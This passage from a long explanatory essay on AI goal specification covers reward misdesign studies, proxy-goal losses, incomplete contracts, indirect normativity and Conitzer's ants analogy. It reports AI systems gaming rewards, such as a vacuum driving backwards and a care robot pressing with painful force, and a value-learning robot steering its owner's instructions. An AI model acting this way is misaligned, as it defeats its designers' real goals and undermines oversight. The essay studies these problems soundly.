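bits. With ten times as many objectives and ten times as many agents, this minimum is a thousand times larger. Asking for closer agreement costs much less, since each halving of ε adds only a fixed amount for given numbers of objectives and agents. The minimum applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, because it counts what they must tell one another, not how hard they must think.

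Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of objectives. The formula supports this only if the number of values is enormous, for instance if there are as many objectives as possible states of a complicated world. It does not imply that a list of fifty would be unmanageable. The result is also about worst cases, and Nayebi describes procedures that do reach agreement, although they may take a very large number of messages. The theorem does not cover the difficulty of stating the objectives, because it assumes they are already written down as exact functions when the conversation starts. The limit it describes is a resource limit that would also apply to a group made up only of machines.

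### Truths closed to human minds

None of these results identifies anything that humans in particular cannot understand. Some mathematicians have been very confident that no such thing exists. Calude's *Complexity, Provability, and Incompleteness* quotes a 1930 speech in which David Hilbert rejected the *ignorabimus* (Latin for "we shall not know") and declared, "We must know, We will know." Gödel's theorem rules out a single formal system that settles every question of arithmetic, but it does not identify a question that people could never answer by any means.

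The linguist Noam Chomsky nevertheless thinks it likely that such questions exist. He distinguishes *problems*, which people are equipped to solve even if they have not yet done so, from *mysteries*, which they are not equipped to solve. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime. Chomsky argues that the human mind also has a definite biological structure, which lets children learn a language quickly but also makes people bad at some other things.

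In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that human minds cannot grasp whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp that thing. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about brains, as objects in space, through the senses. Neither source reveals both, and McGinn argues that no concept people could develop from either one would connect experiences to brains. He thinks the connection is natural and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

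The rat shows that a mind can be closed to something, but people differ from rats in relevant ways. Daniel Dennett objected that animals do not understand the questions they cannot answer, whereas people can state the question about consciousness. That difference is real, but it does not show that people can answer the question, since they can also state the halting problem and no general method solves it. Language and writing also let people build new concepts on old ones for generations. McGinn has to hold that even this process cannot produce the missing concept. Physicists have already arrived at ideas, such as curved space-time, that are remote from anything people perceive, so it is hard to be confident about where the process must stop.

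Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that claims of this sort confuse being unable to imagine how something works with being unable to arrive at a correct theory of it. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space, but mathematicians describe such spaces exactly, prove theorems about them and explain them by analogy with two and three dimensions. People also extend their minds with instruments, notation and the work of others. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a limit on unaided imagination does not entail a limit on understanding. McGinn's argument may show only that the true theory of consciousness would always feel unsatisfying. Closure remains possible, since there could still be theories that people could not reach even with such extensions.

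### What computational universality adds

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling humans *universal explainers*, able in principle to explain anything that anyone could explain. He reasons that an explanation could be beyond people only if it required more speed or memory than they have, or if it were of a kind their minds could not process. Computers and writing can make up for shortages of speed and memory. He rejects the second possibility because all universal computers can perform the same computations, and no physical mind could perform one that they cannot.

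Turing's universal machine, however, has as much time and memory as it needs. A person who carried out one step per second for eighty years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps. An ordinary processor does that many in about a second. Someone who relies on the processor gets the result without following the steps, though there is sometimes a way to check them with less computation, such as an *interactive proof*, in which a checker with modest resources questions a much more powerful prover. Some questions about how neural networks reach their outputs take similarly large amounts of computation to answer.

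Following a program's steps would not be enough to understand it in any case. A person could carry out the subtractions that solve a five-variable problem without any idea of what they were for. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, so a brain could learn to carry that out too. But a person needs paper to run every program, so being able to run them all does not show that the person's brain can acquire every kind of understanding. Someone who used paper to simulate a mind that understands something would not come to understand it just by doing so.

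Some explanations may also be too long for anyone to follow. Some objects have no description much shorter than themselves, and some true statements may have no proof from accepted axioms that anyone could read in a lifetime. If Deutsch counts these as explicable, people could explain them only with unlimited time. If he holds that nothing so long is an explanation, his claim is easier to defend but covers much less. Either way, people cannot use universality to work out which systems they will manage to understand with the time and memory they have.

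Finite resources also make Chomsky's and McGinn's view hard to test. People can search only some of the possible explanations of consciousness, and a new concept might shorten an explanation that is now hopelessly long, as a new axiom shortens some proofs. Failure so far is to be expected whether human minds are closed to the answer or the question is merely very hard.

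## Why is it hard to write down a goal completely?

Theorems about checking programs assume somebody has already stated exactly what to check, and Nayebi's lower bound on agreement starts from objectives written as exact functions. Writing such a statement is a separate problem, and people can fail at it in at least three ways. They may not know what they want. They may know, but not foresee a case in which their words give the wrong answer. Or they may recognise what they want when they see it, but lack a concept exact enough to write down.

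The owner of a robot that carries boxes across a room may struggle to specify its goal completely for three reasons. She may never have decided how much noise she would put up with for faster work. She may not anticipate that somebody will later leave a vase in the robot's path. She may also want the robot to move "carefully" near children, which she can judge by eye but cannot define in speeds and distances. She may settle the question of noise after living with the robot for a week, and discover the problem with the vase during a trial in a furnished room, but neither experience will give her a definition of "carefully".

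People often fail to foresee cases that look obvious afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised front-bumper collisions, and the vacuum started driving backwards. The article's example of a missing concept is truthfulness. People want AI systems to be truthful, but also to protect privacy, avoid insults and keep people safe, and nobody has a full list of the situations in which these other aims should come first.

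### Do human values have a short description?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short rule can specify the outcomes people care about. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but it did so by giving people many separate desires, such as those for food, company, play and knowledge, which do not reduce to one principle. He also argues that leaving out a single value can ruin the result. A powerful mind with every human value except the wish for variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

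In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a machine brings about any outcome its user describes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building, and an explosion throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then be badly injured, and each correction leaves other bad outcomes open. Yudkowsky concludes that no such wish is safe unless the machine judges outcomes by everything the man cares about.

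Human values may have no short description. The evidence for this is that the short descriptions people have proposed, such as "maximise happiness", would justify things that most people reject. Nobody has proved the claim, and Chaitin's theorem gives a reason not to expect a proof. Even if the claim is true, a long description is still finite, so its length would be a resource limit. More time would help only if people could find out what to write.

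A more practical objection is that most tasks don't need a complete account of human values. A specification for sorting doesn't need to mention friendship or boredom, because a sorting program can only produce a list. Yudkowsky's imaginary machine is dangerous because it is free to use any means. How much a person has to specify therefore depends on what the system can affect. The owner of the box-carrying robot, for example, can shorten her specification by clearing the room and locking the door.

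*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that designers could not confine a generally intelligent agent in this way. To be useful, the agent would have to invent its own intermediate goals in situations that nobody anticipated, and Minai holds that no objective a person states can exclude every harm. He supports this claim with a well-known thought experiment about a machine told to make paper clips, which illustrates the danger but does not prove that every objective would fail. He proposes a satisficing standard, *bounded alignment*, under which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone it affects.

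### Goals that depend on facts about the world

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, points out that most goals presuppose some pattern in the world. In his example, a farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. The goal makes sense because hens form a rough order, in which each pecks only those below her. If the first hen pecked the second, the second pecked the third and the third pecked the first, there would be no third place and the goal would not make sense.

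Sorting depends on a similar assumption. A program can put numbers in ascending order because, if one number is smaller than a second and the second is smaller than a third, the first is also smaller than the third. Tennis results don't always follow this pattern. If Ann beat Bob, Bob beat Carl and Carl beat Ann, no list places every winner above the player they beat. A few such cycles in a large tournament may not matter, and Wentworth accepts that an approximate pattern is enough. But when the pattern breaks down altogether, no one can work out from the original sentence what to do. The farmer could try to create a pecking order, or he could go back to his reason for wanting the hen to be third. Wentworth thinks that most of the work of stating a goal precisely is describing the patterns it relies on.

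People can use a pattern long before they can describe it. Farmers understood pecking orders for centuries before researchers measured them, so a goal can be meaningful even if the person who has it cannot define its terms. But a computer given a formula will keep applying it even after the pattern behind it has failed. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose designer scores routes using software that recognises types of terrain. The robot then meets lava, which the designer never considered. The software's classification of the lava is meaningless, so the score is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

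Wentworth applies the same reasoning to human values. He suspects that the brain treats its feelings of reward as evidence about what is valuable, and that "a person's values" refers to whatever this process is estimating. He presents this as a hand-wavy model that researchers could test. If nothing in the brain works even roughly like this, then "do what I value" may have no exact meaning in his sense, and better wording could not give it one.

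### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Leaving something out of a goal does not always do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when it does. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot pursues a *proxy goal*, a stated goal that captures only part of what is wanted, in this case only some of the attributes. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once these are fully used, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

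For example, suppose a town divides a budget of 12 between roads (a), schools (b) and parks (c). The true value is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit spent on any one of them adds less than the one before. The town currently spends 1 on roads, 1 on schools and 10 on parks, and a planner's goal is to maximise √a + √b, which leaves out parks.

| Roads, schools, parks | Proxy goal | True value |
|---|---|---|
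| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the planner does what the residents would want, because the town was spending too much on parks. True value peaks at an equal split and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The town stays better off than at the start until only about 0.08 is left for parks. Someone who judged the planner by early results, or by the proxy score, would have no reason to intervene.

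Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could still take a little more from it and give that to something the proxy includes. The harm may be small. Spending on parks cannot go below zero, so the town loses only 0.26 overall. If it had started with 0.5, 0.5 and 11 (a true value of 4.73), it would have ended slightly better off.

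The loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can get sufficiently bad before it reaches its minimum, as a river can become far more polluted than it is now. Under these conditions, pursuing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Experiments with learning programs have produced similar reversals. In 2022, Alexander Pan and his colleagues found that more capable programs often scored higher on a flawed proxy and lower on the true goal, and that the true score sometimes dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

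One remedy in the model is to forbid the planner from changing anything that the goal leaves out. A higher proxy score then always means a higher true value. In the town, however, this rule keeps spending on parks at 10 and leaves 2 for roads and schools, which is already split in the best possible way, so the planner leaves the budget unchanged. The rule is also hard to apply outside the model, because it requires protecting things that nobody has listed.

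A better remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. At the start, a little extra money adds about three times as much value in roads or schools as in parks, so it makes sense for the proxy to name roads and schools. At 4, 4, 4, extra money adds the same value in all three, and the residents should stop the planner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such supervision can guarantee improvement, provided that the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can criticize them also depends on whether people have time to react.

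The two remedies work best together. In each round, the residents name only the thing most worth increasing and the thing least worth keeping, and hold everything else fixed. They might first have the planner divide money between roads and parks, which gives 5.5 to roads, 1 to schools and 5.5 to parks, for a value of 5.69. Dividing money between schools and parks then gives each 3.25 and leaves roads at 5.5, for a value of 5.95. Further rounds approach the ideal of 6, even though no single proxy mentions all three. The residents can do this without ever writing down a complete goal, provided they can see what is happening and know what they would like more of.

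### Why sensible people leave gaps in contracts

Economists and lawyers already knew this problem from contracts between people. A complete contract would state what each side must do and receive in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why real contracts are almost never complete in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't state what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

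Some gaps in contracts arise because people cannot think of everything, an explanation that the economist Oliver Williamson adopted from Simon's work on bounded rationality. The parties leave other gaps deliberately. If a contingency has one chance in a thousand of costing $10,000, the expected loss is $10, so paying a lawyer $50 to draft a clause about it would be foolish. The parties may also leave out things a court could not verify, such as how hard somebody tried, or postpone a decision until they know more. One side may even keep quiet about a possible problem because raising it would reveal something useful to the other. Greater intelligence would help the parties foresee problems and draft clauses more cheaply, but would not by itself let a court observe effort.

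Economists have therefore studied how to write good incomplete contracts. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that, since somebody must decide what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover, ownership should go to the party whose decisions in those situations matter most. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, if nobody can measure the town's parks, it may be wise to push less hard for roads.

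Contracts can work with so many gaps because courts and customs help fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her way. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. They protect her too, since nobody expects her to finish the job if her employer locks her out. A robot with a reward for each box and no other guidance will ignore the vase.

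*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contrasts employees, who may have interests that conflict with their employer's from the start, with AI systems, which can acquire a conflicting aim simply because nobody managed to specify their objective completely.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing all the customs into the robot's goal as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends on the setting. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients hold the vase sacred. They conjecture that any robust solution needs a machine that can consult people's norms as a worker does, instead of relying on a fixed list. The comparison with contracts is limited, though, because courts usually fill gaps after something has gone wrong. That works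 for a broken vase, which somebody can pay for, but not for harm that nobody can repair.

### Experts writing goals for learning programs

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to maximize the total. The reward formula defines the program's goal exactly, so researchers can test whether it matches what the designer wanted.

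Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Of the ten they studied in detail, nine gave enough information to compare the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the reward formula gave the crash a higher score. This would happen, for example, if a car earned 1 point per metre and lost 100 for a collision. Crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip would then score 400, while staying parked would score 0.

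Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before each formula scored parking above driving. If the penalty in the example were 1,000, a crash halfway would score −500 and a completed trip 1,000, so driving would score higher than parking as long as more than one trip in three succeeded. Even the strictest of the nine formulas would score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The figures for human drivers are rough estimates, however, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game.

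These formulas were for research, and a severe penalty can teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty as a temporary training aid and raise it as the driving improves, while keeping the true goal separate. Few designers had made that separation. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the formula rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of measuring only results. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

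Booth, Knox and colleagues observed this process directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to write a reward function for a tiny simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. The participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer was to give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning methods could learn from it.

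Almost all participants (97 per cent) added hints about how to succeed, such as a reward for not being thirsty. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the final reward functions led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best strategy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

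The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the reward numbers work. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from worst to best, as if they were marking each moment separately. The learning program adds up the rewards, so a small reward for a mediocre condition can add up to more over many steps than a large reward that is hard to reach. Only 30 per cent mentioned this.

Trial and error also led people away from good answers. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had already tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard learning methods. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, because the designer has tuned the reward function to one way of learning. In separate computer experiments with 5,196 reward functions, a high ranking under one setting of the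 learning method was little or no help in predicting the ranking under another.

Language models can now do much of this work. They write a reward function, train a program with it, look at the results and revise the function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that the resulting functions typically far surpass human-written ones on standard tests, but that a high score did not always mean the program did what people wanted. Of 67 trained programs for controlling humanoid robots, nine reached at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. Two hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable scores, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not just odd habits the robots had learned. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored highly for scratching a patient's itch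 at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

The study was small, and its raters were two of the paper's own authors. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.54 on whether it had moved as they expected. Yet they gave the humanoid robots the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. People can be sure that a way of walking is wrong without having a formula for walking properly.

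### Intelligence, effort and feedback

Some of these failures have causes other than a lack of intelligence. Comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for a parked car takes a few minutes of arithmetic. The designers of the driving rewards were certainly capable of this, but they lacked the habit of checking. Mistaking a total for a series of marks is a gap in understanding that teaching could probably close, since some participants avoided the mistake within the hour.

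The participants also had limited feedback. The computer picked one of the grid world's 12 possible layouts at random for each training run. People tried about four reward functions on average, so many could have finished without seeing the layout in which their reward function failed. Booth and colleagues did not vary the participants' ability, time or feedback separately, so it is unclear from their results how much each contributed.

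Better feedback can help the same designer write a better reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), software showed a simulated designer new environments that were likely to expose faults in the current reward. This produced better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked, and some of the useful environments looked easy. However, the experiment relies on the assumption that the designer recognises the right behaviour once shown the case.

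That assumption fails when the important facts are invisible. In the simulated care tasks, human judgments of success from video correlated with the benchmark score at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button. A video does not show how hard a robot is pressing on somebody's arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* sensibly recommends giving automated judges measurements such as force directly, but a designer still has to realise that force matters. Greater intelligence or a conversation with a nurse might help the designer realise this sooner.

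## Can people specify a goal indirectly when they cannot state it?

Someone who cannot state a goal may still be able to name a process that determines it, which is called *indirect specification*. For example, a man who doesn't know which charity most deserves his money can leave it in his will "to whichever charity my sister chooses". This instruction is short and exact, although he doesn't know what it will lead to. His sister does the hard thinking later, when she may know more. He still has to choose the right person and consider what should happen if she dies first or a charity bribes her.

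Researchers have taken indirect specification furthest in work on advanced AI, because many of them doubt that anyone could write out everything people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach to AI *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a designer referring the machine to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

### What people would want if they knew more

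*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and asks for box A. A helper who hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which is box B.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to the whole of humanity and to much harder questions. A machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes they shared. The prediction considers who people wish they were because people reject some of their own desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real reason is hatred, which he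 believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

The machine would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people shared them, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to be more cautious about predicted wishes that would be harder to explain to people as they are now. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, he thinks the machine would have a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. If its predictions became too uncertain, the machine would stop or call a programmer.

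People would still have to specify the process by deciding whose minds to include, how to model them, which changes count as improvements and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky describes the step from knowledge of Fred's brain to a statement of Fred's volition as "something complicated", and notes that naming a program after this step does not make the program perform it. The same name could be given to a program that simulates a potted plant in Fred's place and interprets the waving of its leaves.

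He replies that the programmers don't need to get all this right the first time. The starting process only has to be good enough to work out what process people would prefer, and can then replace itself with that one. He therefore dropped some of his own rules from the starting process while revising the essay. A rule that requires compromise, for example, is hard to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it. He also rejected a version that would give each person their own wish, because nobody could then correct a mistake in how it defined individuals or divided power among them. Treating a six-month-old baby as an individual might be such a mistake, because the baby's mind may contain no wish to become an adult.

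Self-correction reduces how much people must get right, but the first version still determines what replaces it. A process with a wrong model of Fred may also be wrong about which process he would prefer. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge might veto moral progress, since even most American opponents of slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. He left open whether the project would need one.

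### A goal that nobody has to compute

Yudkowsky did not define his process mathematically, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, tried to give an exact definition of a similar one in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

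The definition has four steps:

1. Take detailed measurements of one person's brain and define a mathematical model of the person that explains them.
2. Define an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Consider what would happen if the modelled person could use that computer for as long as they liked and then output a number.
4. Give a real AI system the goal of making that number as high as possible.

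The modelled person could use the computer to create colleagues, study ethics for centuries and simulate the real AI system to see how it behaves. They could then choose a high number if it behaves well and a low one if it doesn't.

Nobody would ever run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is exactly defined even though nobody could count that many primes. The AI system would have to work out the likely result by reasoning, as people do when they predict a friend's opinion. It might conclude that almost anyone who thought carefully for centuries would give a low number to a machine that tortures people.

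A critic in the online discussion of Christiano's summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, showed that an exact definition might still be useless. The critic imagined replacing the brain measurements with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition would then begin with an instruction to search for the measurements that produce this code. It would pick out the same person and the same number, but the machine could learn nothing about the person from it, not even that they oppose torture. Raw brain measurements are less opaque than a hash, but a machine might still be unable to interpret them. The proposed solution is that the machine could use people's understanding of one another, or simply ask them. The critic wondered what it could ask without a definition of "torture".

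Other participants worried that someone shut away to answer a moral question might become resentful, go mad, or use the unlimited computer for entertainment and never finish. In reply, a defender suggested that the person would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and some company. The defender conceded that people who realised they existed only in a hypothetical situation might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

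*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in the model is also an ethical decision. Hungry people may be less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but being able to suffer from hunger may be one of the sources of compassion. The designers also have to choose the person and how long the reflection lasts. One answer may be so clearly the best that every reasonable version of the process would reach it, but the post considers this too uncertain to bet the future on.

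The risk that the process could give different answers probably depends on how far it goes beyond what people already think. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that sometimes one way of extending a concept to a new situation is clearly right, and sometimes several are possible. Telling Fred where the diamond is leaves little doubt about what he wants, but a thousand years of education could turn him into many different people, who might disagree.

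Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different final answers, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one people get as long as it gives them a good place to live. This is satisficing, a sensible reply if people can recognise a satisfactory outcome more easily than they can define one. But they would have to judge the outcome before they were committed to it.

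### Learning the goal from what people do

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed a way for a robot to learn a goal from a real person. Their method, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, builds on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out a goal from behaviour. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same score, based on what the person values. Only the person knows the scoring rule. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible rules, then revises the probabilities as it watches her act. It has a reason to learn what she wants because it cannot score well otherwise.

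One of their examples involves making paper clips and staples. A person can first make two paper clips, two staples or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paper clip at 52 points and a staple at 48. If she maximizes the value of her own batch, she makes two paper clips, for 104 points. The robot learns only that she prefers paper clips, perhaps by a wide margin, so it makes 90 of them, for 4,680 points. She would do better to make one of each. Her own batch would be worth 4 points less, but a robot that takes her choice as a sign that she values the two almost equally will make 50 of each, for 5,000 points.

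She can therefore convey her goal without writing it down, but only if the robot interprets her actions as she intends. The designer still has to specify the possible scoring rules, their starting probabilities, and how a person's actions depend on what she wants. If none of these rules mentions vases, the robot will never learn to value them, however long it watches, and it may sacrifice them as the town's planner sacrificed the parks.

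The assumption about how people act is hard to get right because people make mistakes. When Fred asks for box A, he may want the diamond and wrongly think it is there, or he may want an empty box and correctly think A is empty. We can't tell which from his choice alone. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, including perfect pursuit of one goal and perfectly incompetent pursuit of its opposite. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as any.

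Researchers can reduce the difficulty by building in what they know about people, such as that they usually choose better options more often than worse ones. The robot can also ask questions. Fred's answer would settle the question about the boxes, since he knows that he wants a diamond. But an answer is also behaviour, and people can be mistaken about themselves, as Fred was about his reasons for wanting to kill Steve. Researchers can test a prediction of what someone will do next by waiting to see, but they have no comparable test of what the person would have done without making any mistakes.

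A machine that is still learning its values already has some, and these may give it a reason to interfere with the learning. For example, a cleaning robot that will be scored on its owner's final instructions might steer her towards asking for very little. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) shows how to remove this incentive completely for agents that assign probabilities to different possible goals, but he warns that designers may not want to limit themselves to such agents.

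### Options that nobody could have imagined

Each of these methods uses what people wish now, or would wish after reflection, to guide the machine's choices. That may not work if the machine has options that no human concept fits. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would have such options. He cannot give a direct example, because people could imagine any option he could describe, so he considers how ants might have directed humans.

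Conitzer assumes that the ants have solved every technical problem, so the humans do exactly what the ants' instructions require. The remaining question is whether any instructions would be good. The humans must serve the ants' wishes as the ants understand them, not as a kindly human would, and nobody may enhance the ants' brains. He describes the results in seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

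In the first, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They are good at these tasks but do nothing else, so they never develop a theory of infectious disease. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans keep doing the same tasks and the colonies collapse.

In the second memoir, humans have more freedom and feel strong satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals beside the ants in order to spear them, and some anteaters eat many ants before they are killed. The robot vacuum that drove backwards had a similar fault, but its owner could see what had gone wrong. The ants could not have anticipated the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

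Restrictions might prevent such schemes, but in the next three memoirs they also prevent the humans from stopping a deadly fungus:

- Humans may study the world in their spare time but must go on doing the same tasks. They identify the fungus and do nothing about it.
- Humans may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection.
- Humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal drug is forbidden.

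Conitzer doubts that even the ban on unrecognisable actions would prevent every abuse, because the humans might lead ants towards anteaters in order to enjoy the rescue.

In the sixth memoir, humans must protect what the ants care about most but are free to change everything else. The Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that nobody may modify. Humans fill laboratories on Mars and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants are safe, but they can never leave Earth, because living elsewhere would require a different kind of ant hill. Conitzer suggests they might have liked to go. He is also uneasy about devoting a whole universe to one species on one planet.

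In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The council's members disagree about how to interpret the ants, and asking the ants is hopeless. Conitzer connects this memoir with methods in which a machine is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them from behaviour. The memoir also resembles Yudkowsky's proposal. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

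Some of these failures are more serious than others. In several memoirs the colonies collapse because the ants have limited the humans' methods. Ants could presumably recognise a thriving colony without knowing anything about fungi, so a goal that protected colonies and allowed any means would permit the drug. The sixth memoir comes close to such a goal, and the ants mainly miss an opportunity. Yudkowsky's caution about wishes that are hard to explain would have a similar result, probably keeping the ants off the spaceship. Conitzer allows that people might settle for such limits as long as they acknowledge what they are giving up. He is less sure that anyone could separate what must not change from everything else, or that the protected concepts match anything real. For example, people may care what happens to ghosts, but a machine whose model of the world contains no ghosts would have no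 clear guidance.

Conitzer doesn't dismiss research on these methods. He suspects that many of the researchers have in mind a system less far above us than we are above ants. It might be dangerous because it is fast or exceptionally good at engineering, or it might imitate people well without understanding much. It might know far more than people but have no experience of being human, or it might be able to build a superintelligence without being one. Conitzer thinks several of these systems could threaten human survival, and existing methods could help with some of them.

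A superintelligence might also not be so far beyond us. If people could follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, they could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer is not confident of this, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. The example is weak, since physicists can make exact predictions with quantum theory without being able to picture what it describes. Dennett's objection to McGinn also counts against the comparison with ants, because people can ask a machine what it is doing and why, though they might not understand the answer.

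If a system were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, Conitzer thinks people would have to face some of the hardest problems in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them without needing our concepts, but people might not like what it found. For example, he raises the possibility that the right thing to do would be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. If there are no such facts, a superintelligence could not use them to correct a badly chosen goal.

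Conitzer suggests that specifying goals for a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. The term is adapted from computer science, where researchers who find that a problem is NP-complete usually stop looking for a fast method that solves every case exactly, but still develop methods that work reasonably well in practice. He hopes people can do something similar when specifying goals, over a long period of reflection and perhaps with help from AI systems that are not yet superhuman, if they can avoid a race to build a superintelligence first.

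## How well do people read and check formal specifications?

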